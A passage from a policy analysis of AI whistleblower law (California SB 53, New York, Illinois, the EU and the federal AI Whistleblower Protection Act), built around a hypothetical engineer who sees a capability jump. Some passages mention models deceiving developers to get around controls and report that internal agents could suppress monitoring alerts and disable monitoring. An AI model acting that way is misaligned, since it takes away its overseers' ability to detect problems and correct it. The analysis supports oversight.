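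Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This safeguard is useful because repeated refusals would be noticeable, but it would not protect the employee who spoke.

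OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects these relationships to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. This helps when they already know whom to ask, but much less when an employee has noticed something they have never heard of.

Surveys of AI staff would measure fear better than the accounts of three people in a dispute with their former employer. Wilson and colleagues quoted three replies from the AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey, but without figures, so it is unclear how common any view was. The replies also predate the October dismissals. Measuring the effect of such dismissals would require asking the same staff, before and after, whether they know where to report a danger and trust what would happen next.

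The dismissals are unlikely to have caused all the fear that the three researchers describe, since many signers of *Pacing the Frontier* had already withheld their names in July.

### Reasons to stay quiet that have little to do with money

Some employees would hesitate even if they had no equity to lose and did not expect to be punished, partly because they believe they can do more good by staying. After leaving OpenAI, David Robinson thought he should have stayed to fight for change, though he had found this almost impossible. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon's warning about Anthropic but stayed at the company after Coxon left. Employees who work on safety can reasonably think their replacements would care less about it.

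This belief can delay a warning for a long time even when nobody is dishonest. Balesni had a written proposal, a sympathetic chief scientist and a route to the board, so he had good reason in August to think persuasion inside OpenAI was working. Going to a regulator or a newspaper would have put all three at risk. Employees with the most influence inside a company may therefore be the slowest to warn outsiders, although they also tend to know the most.

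Loyalty to colleagues can have a similar effect. In a letter written a week after their dismissal, the three researchers said they were "immensely proud" to have been part of OpenAI, although they had worked there for only about a year and had far more reason to be angry than most employees. Someone who still works with the people building a model would probably find it harder to report them. Companies can also demand loyalty directly, as OpenAI did, by Aschenbrenner's account, when it questioned him about his team.

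Doubt about their own judgement may be the most respectable reason for employees to stay silent. Pachocki, who knew Astra's design as well as anyone, called the article about it confused. An engineer who had seen only part of the design would have to wonder whether they were confused as well. Waiting for more evidence is sensible when a false alarm could embarrass the employee and use up an official's patience, but models change so quickly that the warning can come too late to be useful.

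Dismissed employees can also lose more than their pay. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they guard similar secrets, so a researcher whom one of them has publicly accused of mishandling information may struggle to find similar work at another. Greenblatt's move to METR suggests that safety nonprofits may be more forgiving, although he was never an OpenAI employee and they have fewer positions to offer. Foreign staff on employer-sponsored visas may have to leave the country unless they quickly find another sponsor, and prospective sponsors may hear the former employer's account of the dismissal first. It is unknown how many AI researchers keep quiet because of this risk.

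## What the law in force protects

A law can make an employer liable for dismissing someone who speaks up, though it can do little about the loyalty or self-doubt that may also keep employees silent. No federal statute gives private-sector workers in general this protection, so AI staff depend mainly on state law, especially California's, because most frontier developers have their headquarters there.

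### Reports that a company broke the law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code bars employers in every industry from punishing an employee for reporting a suspected violation of federal, state or local law to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate it. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The evidence has to support that belief, but the law still protects the employee if the belief turns out to be wrong.

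Section 1102.5 does not protect people who report a danger that breaks no law. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a hypothetical company whose tests show that a model can help someone make a biological weapon once its safeguards have been bypassed. The company releases the model anyway. Unless the release broke some law, the section would not protect a tester who told the government. The engineer in the test case has the same problem, because a company can lawfully let a model do most of its research.

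SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, narrows this gap. It lets some employees report certain dangers even if nobody has broken a law. It also gives AI developers new duties, and under section 1102.5 any employee can report a breach of those duties.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

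The framework may be the most useful of these duties for early warning. It must describe how the company reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". If the company in the test case had promised such a review and skipped it, the engineer could report a violation of state law. But companies write their own frameworks, and SB 53 sets no particular standard for them. A vague promise is hard to break, and a company can drop a promise it no longer wants to keep if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

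The ban on false statements would help less. It covers statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages that risk and whether the company follows its framework. If the company falsely told the public that people still did most of its research, the ban might not apply.

### Who may report a danger

To report a danger that breaks no law, an employee has to be a "covered employee". SB 53 defines this as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The whistleblower chapter lists four kinds of incident:

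- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk.

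LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a broad reading of "covered employee" could include everyone who works on information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights. A narrow reading would include only the safety team, or only its members who handle catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks SB 53 probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but courts may have to decide.

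Even the broad reading leaves out many of the people who would notice a capability jump first. An engineer who sees a training run exceed its forecast has no obvious responsibility for safety incidents, and neither does a finance manager who sees spending on AI agents rise. The engineer in the test case approves a model's research, which does not appear to be a safety job either. A security specialist at the same company might qualify despite knowing much less about the model.

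SB 53 does not protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. A contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are an employee. Because of this possibility, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, suggests that AI developers review their contracts with outside firms.

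SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators. *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, by Ganz and Koch, says that lawmakers cut protection for them at the last minute. A developer could therefore use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from taking a concern to a regulator.

Employees may not be sure that the law applies to their company. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer if it also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two companies that had publicly crossed the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as large. Others have very probably crossed it since, but developers often keep these figures secret.

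### Which dangers count

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

1. Give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
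3. Evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some serious dangers. If a criminal directed a model to attack a power grid, the second condition would not be met, however many people died. Hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not count either. Lawful activity by the federal government is also exempt. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that lawful activity can still be deadly, as nuclear tests in Nevada were. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends that lawmakers cover all routes to harm instead of listing a few.

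A covered employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, told San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". This is a fair complaint about a threshold defined by numbers of deaths and dollar amounts, though the employee does not have to prove that the disaster would happen.

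SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk before harm occurs. The same article states that the law protects employees only after harm has occurred, unless they predict a catastrophe, which makes the law sound weaker for early warning than it is. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm, but the list of these incidents determines who counts as a covered employee and what companies must report. It does not restrict covered employees to reporting incidents that have already happened.

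Automated research is not on the list of dangers. Even if the engineer in the test case were a covered employee, they would have to argue that the model might evade control, and that this could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one incident. Staff mostly approve the model's work, which would support the argument but probably not be enough.

Evidence of tampering would make the case much stronger. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A covered employee who reported this before the company did could have pointed to a specific way a model could escape control.

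The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack would have been a harder case. An autonomous cyberattack is on the list, but they would have needed reasonable cause to expect catastrophic damage, and nobody has reported that the attack came close to causing it. If OpenAI's framework had promised better monitoring, they could have reported more easily that the company had broken its promise than that the poor monitoring was dangerous.

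### Who may receive a report

A covered employee may report a danger to the attorney general or to "a federal authority". They may also report it within the company, to someone with authority over them or to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. They do not have to report it internally first.

The law does not specify whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, and LawAI thinks members might not. Luskin adds that it also doesn't specify whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own reports on internal use, is not on the list of recipients for reports about dangers. But employees can report violations of law to it under section 1102.5 because it is a government agency.

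METR is not on SB 53's list either, so the law would not protect an Anthropic engineer who took a warning to METR's staff in the same office. The engineer would have to rely on whatever promises the company had made.

Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. A covered employee may use it if they believe in good faith that there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, even if their evidence is thin. But LawAI points out that the employee still needs reasonable cause to have a claim for retaliation under SB 53. If someone sincerely reports a weak suspicion and the company works out who they are, they may have no protection even though they used the channel correctly.

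Companies may find it fairly easy to identify people who use the channel. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them from trying, and a company that restricts the channel to covered employees has only a few people to suspect.

The channel does have two useful deadlines. The company must update the person who reported every month on its investigation and response, which is more than OpenAI's policy promises for safety concerns in general. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for anyone accused in the report. Compliance staff therefore could not withhold a covered employee's report from the board indefinitely, which they might do under a purely voluntary policy. On the four-month doubling trend, however, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow by 19% between monthly updates and by 68% in a quarter.

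### Contracts, proof and compensation

SB 53 bars a frontier developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. It would therefore forbid the kind of consent requirement that OpenAI's staff described to the SEC, at least for covered employees making protected disclosures. It would not stop a company from making staff promise not to talk to newspapers.

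Trade secret law may still cause problems for whistleblowers, because the federal immunity for confidential disclosures to officials applies only when the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. SB 53 protects covered employees from being dismissed for reporting a danger that breaks no law, but they might not have the federal immunity if the report reveals a trade secret.

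SB 53 makes it considerably easier for employees who sue for retaliation to prove their case. An employee first has to show that retaliation for the disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against them. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. In the earlier illustration, a company dismissed 60 critics who had broken a confidentiality rule, and half would have lost their jobs anyway. Showing only a 50% chance that a given critic would have been dismissed anyway would not meet the standard.

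This rule could matter in disputes like the one over OpenAI's October dismissals, because the company would have to show how it treated other people who used Signal or spoke to outsiders. The three safety researchers may well have been covered employees, especially the two who, according to KJZZ, had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. But they would have to link their dismissals to a protected disclosure, such as a warning to an executive about catastrophic risk, and a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt or METR would not qualify.

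A judge may also issue a temporary order before the case ends if shown reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and must consider whether the retaliation will frighten other covered employees. An appeal by the company does not suspend the order. This may be the most valuable remedy for early warning, since a final judgment could come years after the model in question.

SB 53 is less clear about how much money an employee could recover. Greenberg Traurig and LawAI expect employees who win to receive damages, and the law allows the court to award reasonable attorney's fees. Luskin objects that the law does not specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and that it permits agreements that send disputes to private arbitration.

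The state's penalty for retaliation is up to $10,000 per violation, while a large developer can pay up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's transparency rules. In the earlier equity example, an engineer who lost their job also lost $7.3 million in unvested units. The maximum penalty for one retaliation violation would be less than 0.2% of that. A lawsuit would be a much bigger financial risk to the company, especially if a court made it pay for the lost equity.

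### What lawmakers narrowed

State senator Scott Wiener added whistleblower provisions to SB 53 in February 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) analysed the March version, which differed from the final law in several ways.

| Point | March 2025 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report a danger | Any employee | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Number of people killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
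| Cyberattacks | Any | Only those without meaningful human oversight |
| Crimes by a model | A broad range, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, without meaningful human oversight |
| Breaches of duty | False or misleading statements about managing critical risk | Any breach of SB 53's transparency rules |

Two of the changes broadened the law by halving the number of victims required and adding breaches that staff could report. The restriction to covered employees was more important and came late. San Francisco Public Press found that lawmakers replaced dozens of lines between 2 and 5 September, days before the final votes.

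The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the removal of contractors from the bill's protections among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Lawmakers had also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and made risk assessments of internally used models confidential, with only summaries going to the Office of Emergency Services. All three changes made staff a more important source of information about capability jumps, even though the bill now protected fewer of them.

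Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He said that if too many people had protection, the number who might use it unfairly against companies "goes really high". The companies' worry about trade secrets doesn't fully explain the change, because the bill protected disclosures to managers, colleagues and officials, and covering more employees would not have extended that protection to disclosures to newspapers.

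Wiener called the right to report dangers that break no law "a very bold new step". San Francisco Public Press replied that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways already let employees and contractors report such dangers. A state panel of AI experts had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. Oakland Privacy and The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, were disappointed with the law's final scope.

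LawAI's more mixed reading seems the most useful. On that reading, SB 53 gives most AI employees little new protection for reporting a lawful danger, but quite a lot for reporting that their company has broken its own safety framework or hidden an incident. How much the law helps with early warning therefore depends partly on what companies promise in their frameworks.

### What happens to a report in California

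Covered employees can use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. During the initial review, officials must keep the caller's identity confidential. LawAI criticizes the outside channels for having no confidentiality requirements, but that criticism applies to the hotline only after the initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests.

The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a separate online portal. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the public and developers can use it to report critical safety incidents confidentially, and companies use it to submit their summaries on internal use. An employee could report an incident there as a member of the public, but doing so would not in itself protect them from retaliation.

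The state may be unable to act on a warning it receives. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken a law, and that the emergency office lacks clear powers to make companies change course. The attorney general may pass reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. In the test case, passing reports on could be the most valuable thing the attorney general's office does, but each transfer would shorten the lead time.

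Employees also have to trust that officials will understand them. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by AIWI, which Koch founded. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. Ganz and Koch don't give the number of respondents, so the result is weak evidence about AI staff in general. They also report that the attorney general's office planned to hire an AI expert. By February 2026 the office was building a programme for AI oversight, accountability and regulation, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, which cites a Reuters interview.

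The California Attorney General's Office has since asked for information more openly. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), a release about the Hugging Face investigation, it invited anyone who knew of similar cybersecurity incidents or risks to contact it online. It repeated the invitation on 16 November, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI.

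California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI said the state appeared to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The suit shows that California will act after an incident. However, the reported claims do not concern retaliation, and the attack was public long before the state sued.

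No retaliation case under SB 53 seems to have become public, nor has any covered employee's report to the attorney general. The reports are confidential, so employees may have used the law without the public knowing. Beginning on 1 January 2027, the attorney general must produce anonymised, aggregated information about the reports every year. The figures will include only covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed, and SB 53 does not require them to show how long employees waited before reporting.

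### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, comes closer to what the engineer needs. It protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a practice that they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger does not have to threaten 50 people or take one of SB 53's listed forms.

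Workers can tell a supervisor or a public body, which under section 740 expressly includes Congress and state legislatures. Before going to a public body, they must normally make a good-faith effort to notify their employer and give it a reasonable chance to correct the problem. This could take valuable time, but the requirement does not apply when the danger is imminent and serious, or when the worker reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act. The second exception fits the test case well, because the company's leaders already know what the model does.

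New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large AI developers to publish safety measures and report incidents. According to San Francisco Public Press, the act relies on existing state law to protect whistleblowers. It should still give staff more to report, because breaking its rules will be illegal.

New York Attorney General Letitia James also urged AI workers on 17 September to report "dangerous" or potentially unlawful conduct, according to Gurrieri (2026) in *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* describes the secure, confidential portal her office offers for these reports. A worker in California can use the portal but may not be able to rely on New York's protection against retaliation.

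Illinois also has a general whistleblower law that covers dangers as well as violations and does not depend on SB 315, the state's frontier AI measure. LawAI highlights the law's lenient standard, which requires only a good-faith belief that an activity poses a substantial and specific danger. A sincere engineer with little evidence could therefore have a better claim than in California. However, few frontier AI staff are likely to work in Illinois.

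### The European Union

The EU's whistleblower directive, which member states implement through their own laws, protects employees, contractors and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation because of a report. LawAI thinks the lack of similar protection for relatives in SB 53 could discourage reporting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where spouses often both work in AI.

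The directive is narrower in subject matter. It protects reports of actual or likely breaches of EU law in listed areas, and the EU's AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of that act. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but many of its duties depend on a company placing a model on the EU market. A capability jump in a model that a company uses only internally may therefore not breach any of the act's duties.

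Staff can report suspected breaches of the AI Act to the European Commission's AI Office, which opened an online reporting tool in late 2025. People can use it anonymously from anywhere. An engineer in Dublin could rely on Irish law if the employer retaliated, but one in San Francisco would probably have no protection under European law.

The directive generally requires the recipient of a report to acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months. The AI Whistleblower Initiative cites these deadlines as a precedent for California. Three months is a long time when models change so quickly, but the person who reported at least knows when to expect an answer.

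### The test case under each law

The table assumes that the company has kept its promises and followed every rule. The engineer works in the place that each law covers.

| Law | Does it cover the engineer? | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Who may receive the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Yes | No | Government agencies, managers, or colleagues who can investigate |
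| California, SB 53 | Probably not, unless the job includes responsibility for safety incidents | Only a catastrophic risk of a listed kind | Attorney general, a federal authority, managers, or covered colleagues who can investigate |
| New York, section 740 | Yes | Yes, if it is substantial and specific | Supervisors, or public bodies after trying the employer, with exceptions |
| New York, RAISE Act | No whistleblower terms of its own | Relies on section 740 | Relies on section 740 |
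| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Yes | Yes, if it is substantial and specific | Government agencies or supervisors |
| EU, whistleblower directive | Yes | No, although likely breaches of EU law count | The employer or the responsible authority, including the AI Office; the public in limited cases |

An engineer who reports a capability jump would have the best chance of legal protection in New York or Illinois, but even there would need to explain what specific danger the model posed. "Our model now does most of our research" describes a change, and an official or judge could reasonably ask whom it endangers. Adding a concrete safety problem might help, for example that the model runs experiments faster than staff can check them. In California, where the engineer is most likely to work, the safest report would be that the company broke a promise in its framework, if it did.

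None of the American laws in the table gives general protection to someone who goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent. EU law protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act in time or the public faces an imminent or obvious danger. Yet almost all known disclosures by AI company staff reached the public through the press or a public statement. An employee in California who did the same could lose their job and have no claim under section 1102.5 or SB 53, even if the warning was correct.

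## What the federal bills would change

Congress has not passed a law specifically for AI whistleblowers, and the existing federal laws that might protect them mostly cover only reports of illegal conduct. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of listed companies, such as Google and Meta, who report fraud against shareholders. Securities law also protects people at private companies who tell the SEC about securities violations, such as lies to investors. Federal trade secret law shields people from liability for revealing a secret when they confidentially report a suspected violation of law to the government, but it does not stop their employer from dismissing them.

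The Whistleblower Protection Act has a broader standard, which includes reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but it covers only government employees, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. A separate law protects federal contractors' employees who report wrongdoing, and it might help staff at developers that sell to the government. However, an engineer whose project had nothing to do with a government contract could expect a dispute over whether the law applied.

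### What staff could report

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792 in the U.S. Senate and its companion, H.R. 3460, in the House) would forbid employers from punishing people for reporting an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

An AI security vulnerability is a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about weak security at OpenAI seems to fit this definition well. The definition also suits a capability jump, because an unreleased model that is ahead of everyone else's is worth stealing. The company's staff could report that the model was poorly protected without having to show that it was dangerous.

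An AI violation is either of the following:

- a violation of federal law related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

Under the federal bill, as in New York, the danger would not have to meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. In *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, Gantt gives the example of an employee who learns that a model can foster emotional attachment in users and contribute to psychotic episodes. That would probably not count as a catastrophic risk in California, but he thinks it would qualify under the federal bill. An employee who turned out to be wrong would still be protected if the belief was reasonable, as in California.

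The bill covers current and former employees in any job, at any employer engaged in commerce. An engineer watching a training run would have the same protection as a member of the safety team, regardless of how much computing power the company had used.

The bill as introduced already covers current and former independent contractors. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) said so in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, written for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a think tank. But a month later, in a shorter piece without Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues wrote that a 2026 version strengthens the bill by extending protection to contractors.

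The bill leaves a gap for people whom the developer does not pay, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker for their work. A freelance tester paid by Anthropic could bring a claim against the company, but a METR employee testing the same model in the same office probably could not.

The bill would protect staff who report to a supervisor, or to a colleague they reasonably believe can investigate or fix the problem. It would also protect staff who go directly to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. It would not protect disclosures to the press, the public or outside evaluators.

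An engineer with concerns about an unreleased model may find it easier to reach a member of Congress than to work out which agency to call. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The members want the caucus to use contacts in industry and the intelligence community to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. A capability jump is neither a malfunction nor a compromise, but the caucus would at least know whom to ask about one.

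### Complaints and remedies

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, under the procedure that already applies to airline workers. They would have to show that their report contributed to the employer's action. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, and the employee had not caused the delay in bad faith, the employee could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury trial.

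The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* presents this as standard procedure that spares whistleblowers the long delays of administrative cases. But 180 days is a long time for someone who has lost their salary and perhaps their visa. The bill allows several years to bring a court case, but the first complaint follows the airline procedure's own rules, so an employee may have less time to file it.

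According to Gitau and colleagues, the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases filed under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries. Small gaps in the AI bill's definitions could likewise exclude many people for years.

An employee who won would get their job back with the same seniority, twice the back pay owed plus interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The employer could not use a contract to remove these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

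Double back pay may be less generous than it sounds, because the bill does not mention equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Suppose an engineer with that total pay receives half of it in equity and is out of work for a year. If a court doubles only the cash, the award is about $557,000, which equals the pay the engineer lost. If it doubles the equity too, the award is about $1.1 million.

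The engineer in the earlier equity example stood to lose $7.3 million in unvested units. Reinstatement might let those units continue to vest, and a court could award further damages, but the engineer could not count on either when deciding whether to speak up.

### The test case under the Act

The engineer in the test case would clearly count as a covered individual. The company has broken no law, so the engineer would have no legal violation to report. They could report a security vulnerability if the company was protecting the model badly, but the test case does not include that either.

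The engineer would be left with the danger provision and, as in New York, would need to describe a specific danger, not just a change in who does the research. Signs that the model was getting around its controls would help show such a danger.

They would also have to reasonably believe that the company had failed to respond appropriately. Gitau and colleagues say no other federal whistleblower law contains this requirement, and they want Congress to remove it. They argue that it forces an employee to establish both a danger and an inadequate response, while the employer can point to almost any response as a defence. Their argument somewhat overstates the burden, because the bill protects a reasonable belief even if the employer's response later proves adequate. But nobody knows what an "appropriate" response to a capability jump would be. If research leaders had held two meetings about the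 model and decided to carry on, a judge might well think they had responded.

The requirement that a company has failed to respond to a danger could do the most harm to the earliest warnings, because the company has not yet had a chance to respond when an engineer first notices the danger. Read literally, the bill might not protect an engineer who told a manager that same afternoon, unless the danger also involved a security lapse or a broken law. The engineer's safest course would be to let the company respond badly before telling an official, which would reduce the lead time. Deleting the requirement would probably do more for early warning than any other change to the bill.

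The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack would have been in a stronger position because they had a concrete weakness to describe. The executives' reply that testing had to be quick would also have been good evidence of an inadequate response. The bill could have protected the employees if they had then gone to Congress. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current law would protect an employee who reported the risk of such an attack to the government.

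### Changes that critics want

Most published criticism of the bill comes from people who want a stronger version to pass. In Lawfare's *A Right to Warn*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI saw no real downside to the bill and said that at most "it doesn't go far enough".

Sayidali and colleagues object that the bill helps only after someone has spoken. It would stop a company from using a confidentiality agreement to defeat a whistleblower's rights, but the company could still ask staff to sign one. They cite a March 2026 report in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that sweeping agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding reports in this way, and one case led to an $18 million penalty. A similar rule for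 AI companies would give them a reason to fix a contract before anyone had to challenge it.

They also want protection for people who are not on a developer's payroll, including academics and invited testers who try to make a model misbehave. A developer can end a tester's access by citing its terms of service. Losing access may punish an outside researcher as effectively as dismissal punishes an employee. A law would have to distinguish this kind of retaliation from cutting off someone who really had broken the terms.

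One proposal is a single sentence that would treat taking back a whistleblower's equity as retaliation. It would have directly addressed the threat to Daniel Kokotajlo's equity. It would do less to stop a company from leaving a critic out of the next share sale, unless the sentence covered that too.

Gitau and colleagues propose wording for these changes and several others.

| Gap in the bill | Proposed change |
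|---|---|
| It covers violations of federal law only | Add violations of state AI laws, such as SB 53 |
| It does not reach evaluators whom the developer does not pay | Cover anyone with written permission to use a non-public AI system |
| It does not mention immigration status | Offer work authorisation and a stay of removal for up to two years, renewable during the case |
| Employees must show that their report contributed to the punishment | Presume retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of a report, unless it proves otherwise |
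| It contains no fine for retaliation | Fine companies up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue per violation |
| It does not protect public disclosure | Protect it if other channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious |

The immigration proposal would probably matter most to researchers on visas who can't realistically report concerns now, because if they were dismissed, their visas could run out before the Department of Labor reached a decision. It would protect them from when they file a credible complaint, so they could stay in the country while the case continued.

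The proposed fine would also be much larger than California's maximum of $10,000 for retaliation. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $50 million.

No AI company or senator seems to have publicly argued against S. 1792 itself. The companies' usual objection, about trade secrets, is weaker here because the bill protects only disclosures made to officials or within the company.

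Trade secrets may be a bigger problem for the employee, because the bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. As under SB 53, the federal immunity might not cover a report of a danger that broke no law, so the company could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and therefore unprotected. Congress could settle this by extending the immunity to every report the bill covers.

Businesses outside the AI industry might also object to the bill's breadth, since it applies to any employer and to any federal violation committed during the use of AI. A warehouse that underpaid its workers while using AI to plan their shifts could conceivably fall under it, although the bill is presumably aimed at companies such as OpenAI.

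### Progress in Congress

Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, later joined them. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, so he could not schedule its first vote. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 organisations that signed a letter supporting the bill. The tracking service BillTrack50 lists no action after the referral.

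In June 2026, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. This was a sensible choice because Congress almost always passes the bill, but senators offered many other amendments to it. Three pages of the Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June list about 90. The Senate ordered each of them to "lie on the table", meaning it received them without taking them up.

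Grassley then tried to pass the AI bill by unanimous consent in late September, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). This faster procedure lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The Senate had used it in May to pass a separate bill on retaliation against contractors (Congressional Record, 21 May 2026). Grassley's attempt evidently failed, because the AI bill was still pending on 5 November. It is unclear who objected or why.

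By 1 December, Congress had not finished the defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that House leaders of both parties supported adding controls on chip exports, but it is unclear whether the final text will include the whistleblower amendment. If it does not, and Congress does not pass the separate bill, the proposal will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

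The bill's prospects might improve once Democrats hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, since four of its seven Senate sponsors are Democrats. But it has had support from both parties since 2025 and still has not come to a vote, so a lack of attention may have been a bigger obstacle than opposition.

### Other bills and the future of state law

The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, also contains whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues consider it a substantial step forward "to an extent", but think Grassley's bill is the strongest proposal. They say all the proposals protect internal and external reports and limit forced arbitration, but think they share the same gaps.

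The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would give outsiders another source of information. OpenAI supports compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Press coverage of the bill has focused on audits and incident reports, and it is unclear what protection, if any, the bill would give staff.

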